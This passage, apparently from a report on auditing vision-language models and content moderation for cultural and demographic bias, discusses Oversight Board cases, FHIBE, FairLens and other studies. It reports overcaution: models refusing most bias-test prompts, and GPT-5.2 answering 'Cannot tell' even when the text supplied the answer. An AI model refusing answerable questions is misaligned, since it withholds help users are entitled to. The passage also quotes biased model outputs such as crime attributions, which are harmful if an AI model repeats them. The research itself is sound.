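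Journalists have also used raciness scores to compare image search results. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) analysed more than 20,000 images and websites and found that searches for "Brazilian women", "Thai women" or "Ukrainian women" returned pictures that Google's own software scored as racier than those for "American women". Searches for "German women" returned more politicians and athletes. The difference in scores probably reflects a real difference in the pictures, but a classifier that gives some women higher scores than others in the same clothes would exaggerate it. Having people from several countries rate a sample of the pictures would show the size of any exaggeration.

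### Himba and Yanomami women on Instagram

Outsiders rarely learn whether a classifier or a person removed a particular picture. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation of Facebook and Instagram, published this information for four posts in its June 2025 decision *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*.

| Post | What flagged it | Who decided | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
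| Photograph of two Himba women from Namibia (Instagram, 2024) | Nudity classifier | The classifier removed it; a human reviewer confirmed this on appeal | Restore |
| Video of a Himba man dancing, with women behind him (Instagram, 2024) | Nudity classifier, twice | A human reviewer removed it; another confirmed this on appeal | Restore |
| Yanomami women in a Brazilian party's post about illegal mining (Instagram, 2023) | A user, then a graphic violence classifier | A human reviewer removed it; Meta's policy experts restored it | Keep |
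| Karo woman from Ethiopia in a German newspaper's post (Facebook, 2023) | A user | Two human reviewers found a violation; a further review kept it up | Remove |

The classifier acted without human involvement only in the first case. In the second, it sent the video for human review, but nobody reviewed the video until it had received more views or reactions and the classifier had flagged it again. The Yanomami case involved a classifier for detecting violence, and the decision doesn't explain what triggered it.

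The nudity classifier correctly recognised that the women in the Himba photograph were bare-chested. Meta's public rules banned "uncovered female nipples" outside a few contexts such as breastfeeding and protest. But experts told the Board that the Himba do not consider this nudity inappropriate or inherently sexual, and that body paint and jewellery express a connection to their ancestors. Nobukhosi Mtshali, a South African student, takes part in the Reed Dance, a ceremony in which young women dance bare-breasted. In Mail & Guardian's *‘Hey Google, our breasts aren’t sexual’* (2017), she similarly distinguished posing "in a sexually suggestive manner" from simply standing in traditional attire.

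In all four cases, the first human reviewers decided as a strict reading of the rule required. Meta had an internal exception for nudity that is customary and socially accepted, but ordinary reviewers couldn't apply it, and Meta had not told them to escalate posts that might qualify. Human review can't correct a judgement error if reviewers must apply the rule that causes it. The two posts that stayed up came from accounts in a Meta programme that gives certain users extra review, and the party also had a personal contact at the company. Meta acknowledged that such a system can lead to unequal enforcement.

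An earlier case involved bad enforcement rather than a bad rule. In 2020 an automated system removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, which included several pictures showing nipples. Meta's rules already allowed nipples to be shown for health purposes, and Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) acknowledges that the removal was an error. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* reports that the Board criticised a "lack of proper human oversight". A more accurate classifier could have prevented that mistake, but even one that followed the public rule perfectly would have removed the Himba photograph.

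### The case for one rule everywhere

Meta's main argument for a strict rule is consent. Its nudity policy removes sexual imagery by default to prevent people from sharing pictures of minors or non-consenting adults. None of the four posts seems to have come from the women shown. Meta argued that the Himba women might not have wanted strangers to publish their pictures, and that other users might sexualise them. It also wants to protect users who are sensitive to nudity because of their culture or age.

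A simple calculation shows why a platform might remove many harmless pictures on these grounds. Let $q$ be the probability that a picture harms the person in it, $L$ the cost of leaving a harmful picture up, and $R$ the cost of removing a harmless one. Removal has the lower expected cost when:

$$qL > (1-q)R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{R}{R+L}$$

If leaving up a harmful picture is 19 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform should remove any picture with more than a 5% chance of being harmful, even one that is 94% likely to be harmless. The argument for removal is strong when a reviewer has a few seconds and no information about the photographer.

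But wrongful removals fall repeatedly on the same few peoples, whose ordinary pictures of daily life break the rule, and the calculation counts each removal as a separate, equally small loss. The Board concluded that a total ban was disproportionate because of this repeated burden. It also thought Meta should have used the available evidence of consent. The Himba women in the photograph were looking into the camera from close up, and other pictures in the post showed them with the person who posted it.

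Meta told the Board that its enforcement technology would make any new exception difficult to apply. The Board replied that Meta already distinguishes protest from other nudity. That reply is only partly convincing, since detecting a banner or a crowd may be easier than judging whether a custom is genuine. Google told the Mail & Guardian that YouTube's policy was not to restrict nudity where it is "culturally or traditionally appropriate", so a global platform can at least adopt such a rule.

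The Board recommended that Meta publish its exception but apply it only when a case reaches specialist staff. A classifier could therefore still remove another Himba photograph, and the user would have to get the attention of someone authorised to restore it. To help such cases reach specialist staff, the Board suggested that reviewers look for hashtags, location tags and visual signs such as body paint, feathers or ceremonial objects. These signs would help with the Himba pictures but could also favour people who match an outsider's idea of Indigenous dress. Meta agreed in *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) to explore publishing more details of the exception but didn't commit to publishing them.

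### Runes, the kolovrat and the swastika

Symbols raise the same difficulty because a religion and a hate group can share one. In *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), the Oversight Board describes how Meta sorts symbols linked to banned groups and ideologies.

| Group | Symbols | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First (very short list) | Notorious emblems that banned groups use heavily | Reviewers treat them as violations |
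| Second (much longer) | Symbols used mostly in connection with such groups | Reviewers treat them as violations unless the context is allowed, such as political discussion |
| Third (very short list) | Symbols that are also common in harmless contexts | Specialists judge the context |

The second group includes the kolovrat, a type of swastika that both neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. The third includes the Odal rune, which the Nazis adopted from an old European alphabet. Meta's policy experts, not a classifier, decided all three cases before the Board. They removed a post that combined the kolovrat with the words "Slavic Army", and another that showed the Odal rune with the slogan "Defend Europe" and a swastika necklace. They left up a post that showed drawings of the same rune with a neutral account of its history. A program that only detected the rune could not have distinguished between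 the two posts that contained it.

Meta removes even a third-group symbol as an "unclear reference" if it appears with no caption or context, but someone photographing a carving for people who already know what it means may see no need to explain it.

The Board agreed with all three decisions but split on the kolovrat. A minority objected to automatically linking Slavic pride with white nationalism. Public opinion is divided too. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one commenter argued that Meta should restrict any symbol a hate group has co-opted. According to The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, the Anti-Defamation League acknowledges the swastika's older uses but says the Nazis "permanently converted" it into a symbol of hate. The commenter's rule, applied literally, would cover the swastikas on Hindu, Buddhist and Jain temples, even if a classifier accurately told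 them apart from the Nazi emblem.

Meta's Oversight Board found that the company doesn't collect detailed enough data to show how often it wrongly removes symbols. The Board asked for a system that detects sudden spikes in removals of harmless posts, which would catch a new error affecting thousands of people at once. If a small religious community lost a few pictures every week, there would be no spike, so Meta would also need to check a random sample of removals for each symbol.

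### A written policy and annotators who know the custom

An auditor has to decide which pictures the policy allows before counting false positives. Suppose a nudity filter flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary harmless pictures and 95 of 100 pictures of women whose traditional dress leaves the chest bare. Under a policy with an exception for customary dress, annotators find 80 of those 100 pictures acceptable. The filter flagged 76 of those 80, and these are false positives.

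| | No exception | Exception for customary dress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allowed pictures | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Allowed pictures flagged | 10 | 86 |
| False positive rate, all allowed pictures | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| False positive rate, traditional dress | – | 95% |

The filter's output is the same in both columns. An audit under the first policy would find nothing wrong with how the filter treats traditional dress, because that policy defines every such picture as a violation. Auditors should therefore report separate results for the platform's written policy and for a policy that allows traditional dress. The difference between the two results measures the effect of the rule, which retraining the filter wouldn't remove.

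To apply the second policy, the auditor needs annotators who know the custom and can read the caption. The German newspaper used its picture of a Karo woman to illustrate an article about Mayan parents in Mexico. Bare chests are customary among the Karo but not among the Maya, so someone who saw only the photograph would miss the problem. The Board's members agreed about what the picture showed but disagreed about how serious the mismatch was. The majority thought it misrepresented the woman's culture and harmed her dignity, while a minority called it a minor mistake and would have kept the post.

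Annotators from different countries disagree often. *Multi3Hate* (2024) had people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judge whether 300 memes, translated into their own languages, were hateful. On average, the majority verdicts of two countries matched for 74% of the memes, and those of the United States and India for only 67%. If both countries had called half the memes hateful, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be:

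$$\kappa = \frac{0.67-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.34$$

The reasons annotators gave for disagreeing included different histories of colonialism and antisemitism, and different norms about nudity, diet and the authority of fathers. But some disagreements came from bad translations or memes that were ambiguous in any culture. An auditor should correct the translations and ask for second opinions before attributing a disagreement to culture.

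A majority vote is a poor way to settle the remaining disagreements between annotators. If three Himba annotators call a picture ordinary and six outsiders call it sexual, the vote reflects how many of each the auditor hired. It helps to ask separate questions, because anyone can say whether a nipple is visible, but Himba annotators are better placed to say whether the dress is customary on that occasion and whether the caption misrepresents it. The platform is then responsible for the policy it uses to make a decision based on those facts.

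If the Himba annotators disagree, the auditor should publish the split and calculate the error rate under each reading. A platform could also exempt contested pictures from automatic removal and send them to specialists. Consultations can easily miss the relevant people. Of the 100 comments the Board accepted in its own consultation on symbols, 95 came from the United States and Canada and two from Central and South Asia.

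### Language models as moderators

Vision-language models could improve on raciness filters because they can process a policy and a caption along with the picture, but early tests found a cultural bias. The five models tested in *Multi3Hate* agreed more with American annotators than with annotators from the other countries, even when the meme and the question were in those annotators' language.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a harmless meme that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, classified as hateful. Both models' explanations cited derogatory language that the meme didn't contain. The study attributes the error to the single word "Jewish" and suggests that safety training made the models oversensitive to it. The explanations fit that account, but a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of what caused its answer. Replacing "Jewish" with "Norwegian" and leaving the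 rest of the meme unchanged would test the idea directly.

Platforms are automating moderation without waiting for better evidence. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta was automating more of its moderation even after blaming system errors for restrictions on an American protest coalition, a Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president. In August 2026, India's government asked Meta to keep people involved, warning that keyword-based takedowns can remove legitimate posts, according to Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026). The Oversight Board has since received public comments on language models in moderation, including CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which lists interpreting context as a persistent problem.

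None of these tests or disputes involved traditional dress. An auditor could start with the Board's four cases and give a model each picture with its real caption, a false caption and no caption. The auditor would run the test first under Meta's public rule and then with the exception for customary nudity added. Under the public rule, the caption should not change the model's decision on the Himba photograph. With the exception, a model that follows the policy should allow the photograph when the caption names the Himba, and should flag a picture of a Karo woman when the caption presents her as Mayan. If the model allowed all the versions or removed them all, its ability to read captions would not help the people in the pictures.

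## Current vision-language models, tested with consented photographs and questions about culture

A chat-type vision-language model answers in sentences instead of scores, and it can decline to answer. The leading models of 2025 declined most of the questions that earlier audits asked, so researchers have had to find other questions. Some now examine what happens inside the model before it answers.

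### Turning sentences into counts

The simplest solution is to have the model choose between two answers, as Fraser and Kiritchenko did with "skier" and "robber". An auditor who wants open-ended answers can search them for words on a list or have another language model judge them, but a word list ignores context and the judging model may have its own biases.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, grouped answers by meaning. They asked six models the same questions about the same pictures, ten times each. A language model then compared the answers in pairs and put two in the same cluster if each implied the other. If a share $P_j$ of a model's ten answers falls in cluster $j$, the semantic entropy is:

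$$H = -\sum_j P_j \ln P_j$$

The entropy of the ten answers is 0 if they all mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. Liao and colleagues looked for cases in which one model's answers were uniform but differed from those of the other five. They found 142, and human reviewers confirmed 137. For example, when the question was about the positive qualities of a Black person in a picture, LLaVA-NeXT's answers described physical features in evaluative terms, while InternVL2's included a warning that a picture doesn't reveal personality.

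This method can find a model that behaves unusually, but it misses any bias that all six models share.

### Photographs of people who agreed to the test

Most of the image datasets that researchers use to test for bias came from the web, and the people in them never agreed to take part. Sony AI's FHIBE contains pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas who gave written consent. They can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the payment, which for the median person was 12 times the applicable minimum wage. When someone withdraws a picture, Sony tries to replace it with a similar one.

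The participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and trained annotators outlined faces, bodies and clothes. Alice Xiang, who led the project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that Sony asked for pronouns because people commonly share them in public, whereas sex and gender identity can be more sensitive. Sony's terms forbid using the pictures to train classifiers of race or gender.

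Collecting photographs with consent was expensive. Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 on 28,703 pictures and kept 10,318. They spent about $450,000 more on legal work, quality checks and a data platform. They rejected 5,855 pictures for problems with consent or copyright forms, and later another 3,848 that showed signs of fraud, such as already appearing online. The higher fees for people who were hard to recruit may have encouraged some participants to submit pictures of strangers.

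The researchers checked 400 of the remaining people more closely, found 14 whose pictures were online, and removed them too. If the same share holds for the roughly 1,600 people they didn't check this way, about 55 more have pictures online, though some of them may have submitted their own.

About 45% of the pictures in FHIBE come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, but only 4.4% from Europe, so it measures errors much better for Africans than for Europeans. The people in the pictures tend to stand close to the camera, in the centre of the frame. Many models did better on FHIBE than on web pictures, so their error rates may be higher in ordinary use.

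The detailed annotations can change how developers fix a gap in accuracy. Programs that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to hairstyles, which varied more in that group. A developer could therefore make the program less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women's faces.

Most of the FHIBE tests covered specialised programs for eight tasks, such as finding faces or outlining bodies. The only two vision-language models tested were OpenAI's original CLIP, from 2021, and the version of BLIP-2, from 2023, with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. Newer models had replaced both well before *Nature* published the study in November 2025.

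CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. It also tended to describe people of African ancestry as being outdoors, and people of African or Asian ancestry as being in the countryside. The photographs could explain part of this, since more than 70% come from lower-middle-income countries and some may really have been taken in rural places.

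To test the outdoor association more directly, the researchers blacked out the person. CLIP then recognised indoor scenes more accurately and outdoor scenes less accurately, so it had probably been using the presence of a person as a sign that a scene was outdoors. The effect was especially strong in photographs of people of African ancestry.

### "What is this person convicted of?"

Xiang and colleagues asked BLIP-2 why the person in each picture was likable, what the person's job was, and "What is this person convicted of?" None of the questions mentioned gender or ancestry. The answers about likability included "because she is a woman". When asked about the person's job, BLIP-2 sometimes gave an ordinary occupation such as teacher, but sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief".

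Nothing in the photographs could justify an answer to that question, but BLIP-2 gave one for 36.3% of them, or roughly 3,700. Toxic answers were more common for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". The results for ancestry and skin tone aren't independent, because many of the same people are in both groups.

Xiang and colleagues counted an answer as toxic if it contained any word from a list in their supplement. The list includes "murder", "terrorist" and "assault", but also "child", "victim", "crime" and "battery". By this rule, "he has not committed any crime" would count as toxic but "robbery" would not. Although the rule is the same for every group, it could distort the comparison if BLIP-2 invented different crimes for different groups. Human raters could check this by reading a sample of the answers for each group.

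The researchers had also tried asking "What crimes did this person commit?", which BLIP-2 answered for only 19.2% of the pictures. They chose the wording that produced more answers. That makes sense for a study of the content of the model's answers, but it means 36.3% isn't an estimate of how often BLIP-2 attributes crimes to people in general.

### How refusals can hide a bias

Suppose a model answers a share $a_g$ of the loaded questions about group $g$, and a share $h_g$ of those answers is harmful. The rate of harmful answers among all the questions is:

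$$H_g = a_g \times h_g$$

In this invented example, the rates for two groups are equal:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions answered | 80% | 40% |
| Harmful share of the answers | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful answers among all questions | 8% | 8% |

An audit that reported only the bottom row would find no gap, although the model's answers about group B are twice as likely to be harmful. If the developer then trained the model to refuse 99% of such questions for both groups, the bottom row would read 0.1% and 0.2%. That would protect many people from insults, but the bias would remain in the answers the model still gave, and it might appear in answers to questions that don't trigger a refusal.

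Models refuse prompts often enough to make earlier bias tests unusable. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 prompts from each of four recent bias tests. Depending on the test, GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 81% and 100%, and the open model InternVL3.5 (38B) between 61% and 80%. On one of the four, Fraser and Kiritchenko's set of matched scenes, GPT-5 refused 52% and Claude 81%.

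A model may also refuse to answer questions about pictures of some groups more often than others. Liao and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about pictures of Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of questions for any group.

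Each group had only ten generated pictures, so a few unusual ones could have affected its rate, but the gaps persisted with ten real photographs per group. The refusals also included empty answers, which may have been technical failures and made up about a fifth of the total for Qwen2-VL.

When a model refuses questions about some people's photographs more often than others', both the refusals and the answers can do harm. If the question is about someone's character, the model guesses more often about the people whose photographs produce fewer refusals. If a blind user asks what a friend is wearing, the service fails that user by refusing.

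### When "cannot tell" is the right answer

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested whether models refuse to answer at the right times. A refusal can be correct, because no one can tell from a face whether a stranger is a security threat. The study showed eight models 1,505 real photographs of faces, with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions came with text that supplied the answer, such as a statement that a job candidate met all the requirements. Others had to be answered from the face alone, and the correct answer was "Cannot tell".

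The table gives results for four of the models. An unsupported label is any answer other than "Cannot tell" when the face was the only evidence.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsupported labels | Largest gap between groups in unsupported labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ovis2.5 (9B) | 93.8% | 5.4% | 7.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 4.4 points |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 35.0% | 82.2% | 9.3 points |
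| Llama-3.2-Vision (11B) | 21.9% | 99.0% | 0.7 points |

The gap alone would make Llama-3.2-Vision look like the fairest of the eight models, because it guessed about nearly everyone. Ovis2.5 rarely guessed, but its gap is larger than its average rate, so its guesses were spread very unevenly across the groups.

GPT-5.2 nearly always declined to judge a face, but it got almost a quarter of all the questions wrong. Many of its errors must have come from questions in which the text supplied the answer. It may have learned to avoid judging people so thoroughly that it answered "Cannot tell" even about a candidate whose qualifications were stated. A judging model found bias in 1.8% of GPT-5.2's free-text answers, the lowest rate of the eight models.

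A model can also score as fair because it failed to detect which group a person belonged to. *Melange* (2026), a test with 12,640 scenarios shown in generated pictures, checks for this by asking models to identify the person's group. On average, seven models identified gender correctly in 99.7% of cases and race in 93.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The fairness scores did not change when the analysis included only pictures the models had interpreted correctly.

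### Stories for a user who attaches a photograph

Hirota and colleagues avoided refusals by giving the model tasks unrelated to the person in the picture. They attached a portrait from FairFace with the note "I've attached my photo" and asked the model to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a term such as linear algebra, or answer multiple-choice exam questions. None of the five models they checked for refusals declined any of these prompts.

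The portrait gives no information about the user's knowledge or interests. If the stories or explanations differ systematically between groups, the model must have used the user's apparent gender or race, or something else in the portraits that differs between the groups. The researchers matched the groups on other characteristics, so the men and women had the same mix of ages and races.

They measured differences with the total variation distance, which compares an observed distribution $P$ with an even one, $Q$:

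$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

Suppose 40 stories are about mechanics, 32 written for men and 8 for women. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 each, so the distance is 0.3, or 30 when multiplied by 100. Hirota and colleagues tested 20 models this way. The table shows scores for five of them, where 0 means no bias.

| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Explanations, race | Exams, gender | Exams, race |
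|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3 (27B) | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3.5 (14B) | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Stories for men featured more mechanics, and stories for women featured more nurses. Health workers appeared more often for Black users, and lawyers appeared more often for White users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give White users more technical explanations of physics terms. A low score on one task was a poor predictor of scores on the others, as correlations between tasks ranged from −0.11 to 0.21.

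Part of each score may be chance. If a job comes up in only ten stories and the user's gender has no influence, the split will still differ from 50/50 by about 12 points on average. Much of GPT-5's gender score of 14.5 could therefore be noise, depending on how many rare jobs went into it. Randomly shuffling the portraits between groups and recalculating the scores would show how much. Chance can't easily explain why InternVL3.5 scored three times as high as GPT-5 on the same task.

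The gender scores for stories may also have another explanation. A model might write a female main character for a female user, which Hirota and colleagues accept as harmless personalisation, and then give that character a stereotyped job. The bias would then concern fictional women more than the user. Comparing only stories whose main characters have the same gender would separate bias about the character from bias about the user.

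The four commercial models averaged 19.0 on stories, and the 16 open ones averaged 29.3. Their averages on explanations were nearly equal, at 4.5 and 4.7. Hirota and colleagues suggest that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce bias by continuously monitoring and updating their models. The study's figures give mixed support for this, since the gender score for stories rose from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21.6 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all four commercial models, so the scores don't describe their current products.

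### Faceless florists and hairdressers

A model that gives neutral answers may still have a bias in the vectors it uses to produce them. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) looked for this kind of bias using pictures of people whose gender wasn't visible. They used a Google image model to generate 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing workers from behind or without a visible face. A person checked every picture and removed any with a clear sign of gender.

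When the researchers asked what the worker was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned a gender. LLaVA sometimes did, usually calling the person a man. They then asked the models, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows how often the models answered "male", next to the share of US workers in each occupation who are women.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL (7B) | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | InternVL2.5 (8B) |
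|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

A model that had simply learned who does which job would have guessed "female" for nearly all the hairdressers. To see whether the models associated the pictures with women internally, Marin-Llobet and colleagues examined the vectors for small patches of each picture. A model passes these through a series of layers, each of which changes them a little. At each layer, the researchers translated a patch's vector into the space the model uses for text and found the 20 closest words in a list of male and female terms. The patch's score is the average:

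$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is +1 for a female word such as "mother" and −1 for a male one such as "father". If 14 of the 20 closest words are female, the score is 0.4. The whole picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest associations.

For firefighters, the vectors leaned male in every layer. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they leaned female in the middle layers, but the association collapsed in the last ones and the models mostly answered "male". The researchers found no occupation for which the vectors leaned male and the answer was "female".

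The strength of this mismatch varies by occupation. Averaged over the four models, 91% of guesses for hairdressers were "male", compared with 53% for preschool teachers.

Several checks support the measure. Pictures without people scored close to zero, and shuffling the male and female labels in the word list removed 98% of the signal. Adding a "female" direction to the middle-layer vectors changed the answer from "male" to "female", while a random change of the same size did not. The vectors therefore seem to influence the answer, though the researchers haven't established how the last layers weaken the female association.

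The same weakening appeared, more mildly, in a version of Qwen2-VL without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid offence, so the weakening didn't originate in that training. Clothing colour also affected the associations, with a pink hat roughly halving the male association for construction workers and pink scrubs more than doubling the female one for nurses compared with blue scrubs.

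The pictures may have contributed to the male answers. An image generator asked for a faceless hairdresser might draw broad shoulders or short hair by default, and a checker could miss such hints. Results were similar for real photographs, but these covered only construction workers and nurses. The question also named "male" before "female", so some models may have favoured the first option, and reversing the order would test this.

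People rarely ask a model for a forced guess. As with Google's blocked ape labels, the more practical concern is software that uses the vectors directly, such as a photo search or a hiring tool. All four models are small, and at least two have newer versions that the study didn't test, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

### Questions about ceremonies, food and dress

FHIBE marks the outline of a headdress or a full-length garment but doesn't record what the garment is or what occasion it is worn for, so it can't show whether a model would recognise an Indian bridegroom. Tests of cultural knowledge fill this gap with questions from people who know the custom.

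GD-VCR, a test that Yin and colleagues built in 2021, uses stills from Western, East Asian, South Asian and African films and television series. The models choose among several answers about what is happening. Two larger collections followed in 2024. In CVQA, local speakers from about 30 countries wrote multiple-choice questions in their own languages and in English. CulturalVQA covers 11 countries and requires short free-form answers to questions about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions.

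A question of this type might accompany a photograph of an Ethiopian coffee ceremony and ask what snack the host usually serves with the coffee. The answer is popcorn, which may not be in the picture. A model that recognises the pot and cups could still fail, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean a recognition error.

The 2024 models, including GPT-4V, did much better on CulturalVQA's questions about North America than on those about Africa. They also did better on clothing and rituals than on food and drink. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4V several times, so the ranking of regions may have changed. Current models may also have been trained on the questions, because such collections are public. New photographs and questions would avoid that problem.

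Accuracy alone doesn't show how harmful a model's mistakes are. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions about festivals correctly. The first calls the other 30 festivals "a celebration" or confuses them with similar ones. The second makes the same kinds of mistake on 18 and calls the remaining 12 riots or drunken brawls. A platform that used the second model to moderate content might remove pictures of those 12 festivals. An auditor should therefore sort wrong answers into vague, mistaken and degrading ones, and report the share of each by region.

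A model may also name a ceremony correctly and then describe it as primitive. A multiple-choice test would record only the correct name, so an auditor needs open-ended answers to find such degrading judgements.

Visible signs of religion need similar care. In *Melange*, models correctly guessed the religion of people in generated images in 84.8% of cases. Beliefs aren't visible, so the image generator had evidently added clues such as headwear. A biased answer may therefore be a reaction to a headscarf, and the test can't show how the model would treat a Muslim woman without one.

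Generated pictures, which Howard and colleagues used to vary race and gender within a scene, are a poor basis for questions about dress. The generator may draw a stereotyped costume, and the model would then be tested on clothing that nobody wears. Photographs from participants who explain the occasion themselves would be more reliable. At FHIBE's average of $10.75 per collected picture, 1,000 such photographs would cost about $11,000 before any checks or legal work.

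### What developers disclose

Outsiders can test a model's answers, but they need the developer's help to explain them. Hirota and colleagues note that OpenAI says it filtered GPT-4o's training data and trained the model further to reduce harmful or biased output. Google reports measures against harmful content for Gemma3, while the papers on the other open models in the study don't report comparable safety training. For most of the 20 models, the developers disclosed too little to separate the effects of training data from those of later corrections. Gemma3 often scored worse than models without reported safety measures, so a developer's description of such measures can't replace testing.

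A developer that publishes an image bias test should give the exact model version, the questions, and the rates of refusals and harmful answers for each group. It should also say whether it tested the finished product or the model directly, because a product may add instructions or filters that change the answers.

Sony has begun using FHIBE this way internally. Xiang told AIhub that several teams had checked their models with it before the public release, and that its results now appear in the fairness assessments that Sony's AI governance office reviews. She didn't say in the interview what those assessments found.

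## Training sets built to correct the bias

To change what a model learns, developers can build a counter-bias training set, which is meant to correct a known imbalance. They can collect the missing images, give some existing ones more weight, or generate new ones. Other responses to a gap between groups leave the model itself unchanged. Google hid a gap by blocking ape labels, and Menon and Vondrick rewrote the descriptions of weddings that a classifier compares with each picture.

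### Google's Inclusive Images Challenge

In 2018, Google held the Inclusive Images Challenge, a year after Shankar and colleagues found few pictures from India or China in Open Images. Entrants trained classifiers on 1.7 million Open Images pictures. Google then tested the classifiers on photographs that volunteers around the world had taken of their surroundings.

*The Inclusive Images Competition* (Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to find methods that work for places and cultures missing from the training data. The rules therefore banned other training images, pretrained networks and information about where a photograph came from. But Google gave entrants the correct labels for 1,000 of the volunteers' photographs, and the winning entry relied on them, so the contest also tested how much a very small set of labelled photographs can help.

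Ostyakov and Nikolenko (2019), in *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift*, describe that entry. They trained several networks on Open Images and then used the 1,000 photographs to retrain the last layer, which turns the feature vector into label scores. A photograph could have several correct labels, so the competition used a score that combines two measures:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

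Precision $P$ is the share of returned labels that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of correct labels that the classifier returns. If a photograph has four correct labels and the classifier returns five labels, two of them correct, then $P$ is 0.4, $R$ is 0.5, and the score is 0.48.

| Version | Open Images pictures | Volunteers' photographs, first test | Volunteers' photographs, final test |
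|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not retrained | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Retrained on the 1,000 photographs | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Retrained on an even mix of old and new pictures | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Winning combination | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Retraining on the new photographs alone raised the final score by half but halved the score on Open Images. Mixing in old pictures seems to have avoided most of that loss, but the resulting score of 0.71 may be too high because the old pictures in the mix came from the same set that Ostyakov and Nikolenko used to calculate it.

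Most objects looked much the same everywhere, so they concluded that unfamiliar-looking objects were not the main problem. But some labels were far more common in the volunteers' photographs than in Open Images. Suppose "plant" applies to 5% of the old pictures and 40% of the new ones. Retraining the last layer can raise the score for "plant" in every picture without making the network any better at recognising plants. This would explain how 1,000 photographs could help so much when there were 7,178 possible labels. It would also explain why only one of the five best entries recognised an Indian bride, a result reported in MIT Technology Review's *AI has a culturally biased worldview*.

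The winners also benefited because the final test happened to have a similar geographical mix to the first, so the 1,000 photographs were good preparation for both. A developer with no photographs from a region wouldn't have this advantage.

VentureBeat reported that Google would release 500,000 more diverse pictures after the competition. This was apparently Open Images Extended. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dataset has 478,000 pictures, more than 80% of them from India. It could help classifiers with Indian weddings but would do little for Ethiopian ones.

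### Photographs of stoves, soap and dustbins

Ramaswamy and colleagues built GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 photographs, to get a more even spread of images. Through the company Appen, they paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, from hairbrushes to religious buildings.

To test GeoDE as training data, the researchers trained the last layer of a network on 38,353 ImageNet pictures. They then replaced 29,820 of these with GeoDE pictures and trained it again. Accuracy on other GeoDE pictures rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe, so the gap between the two regions shrank from 7.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

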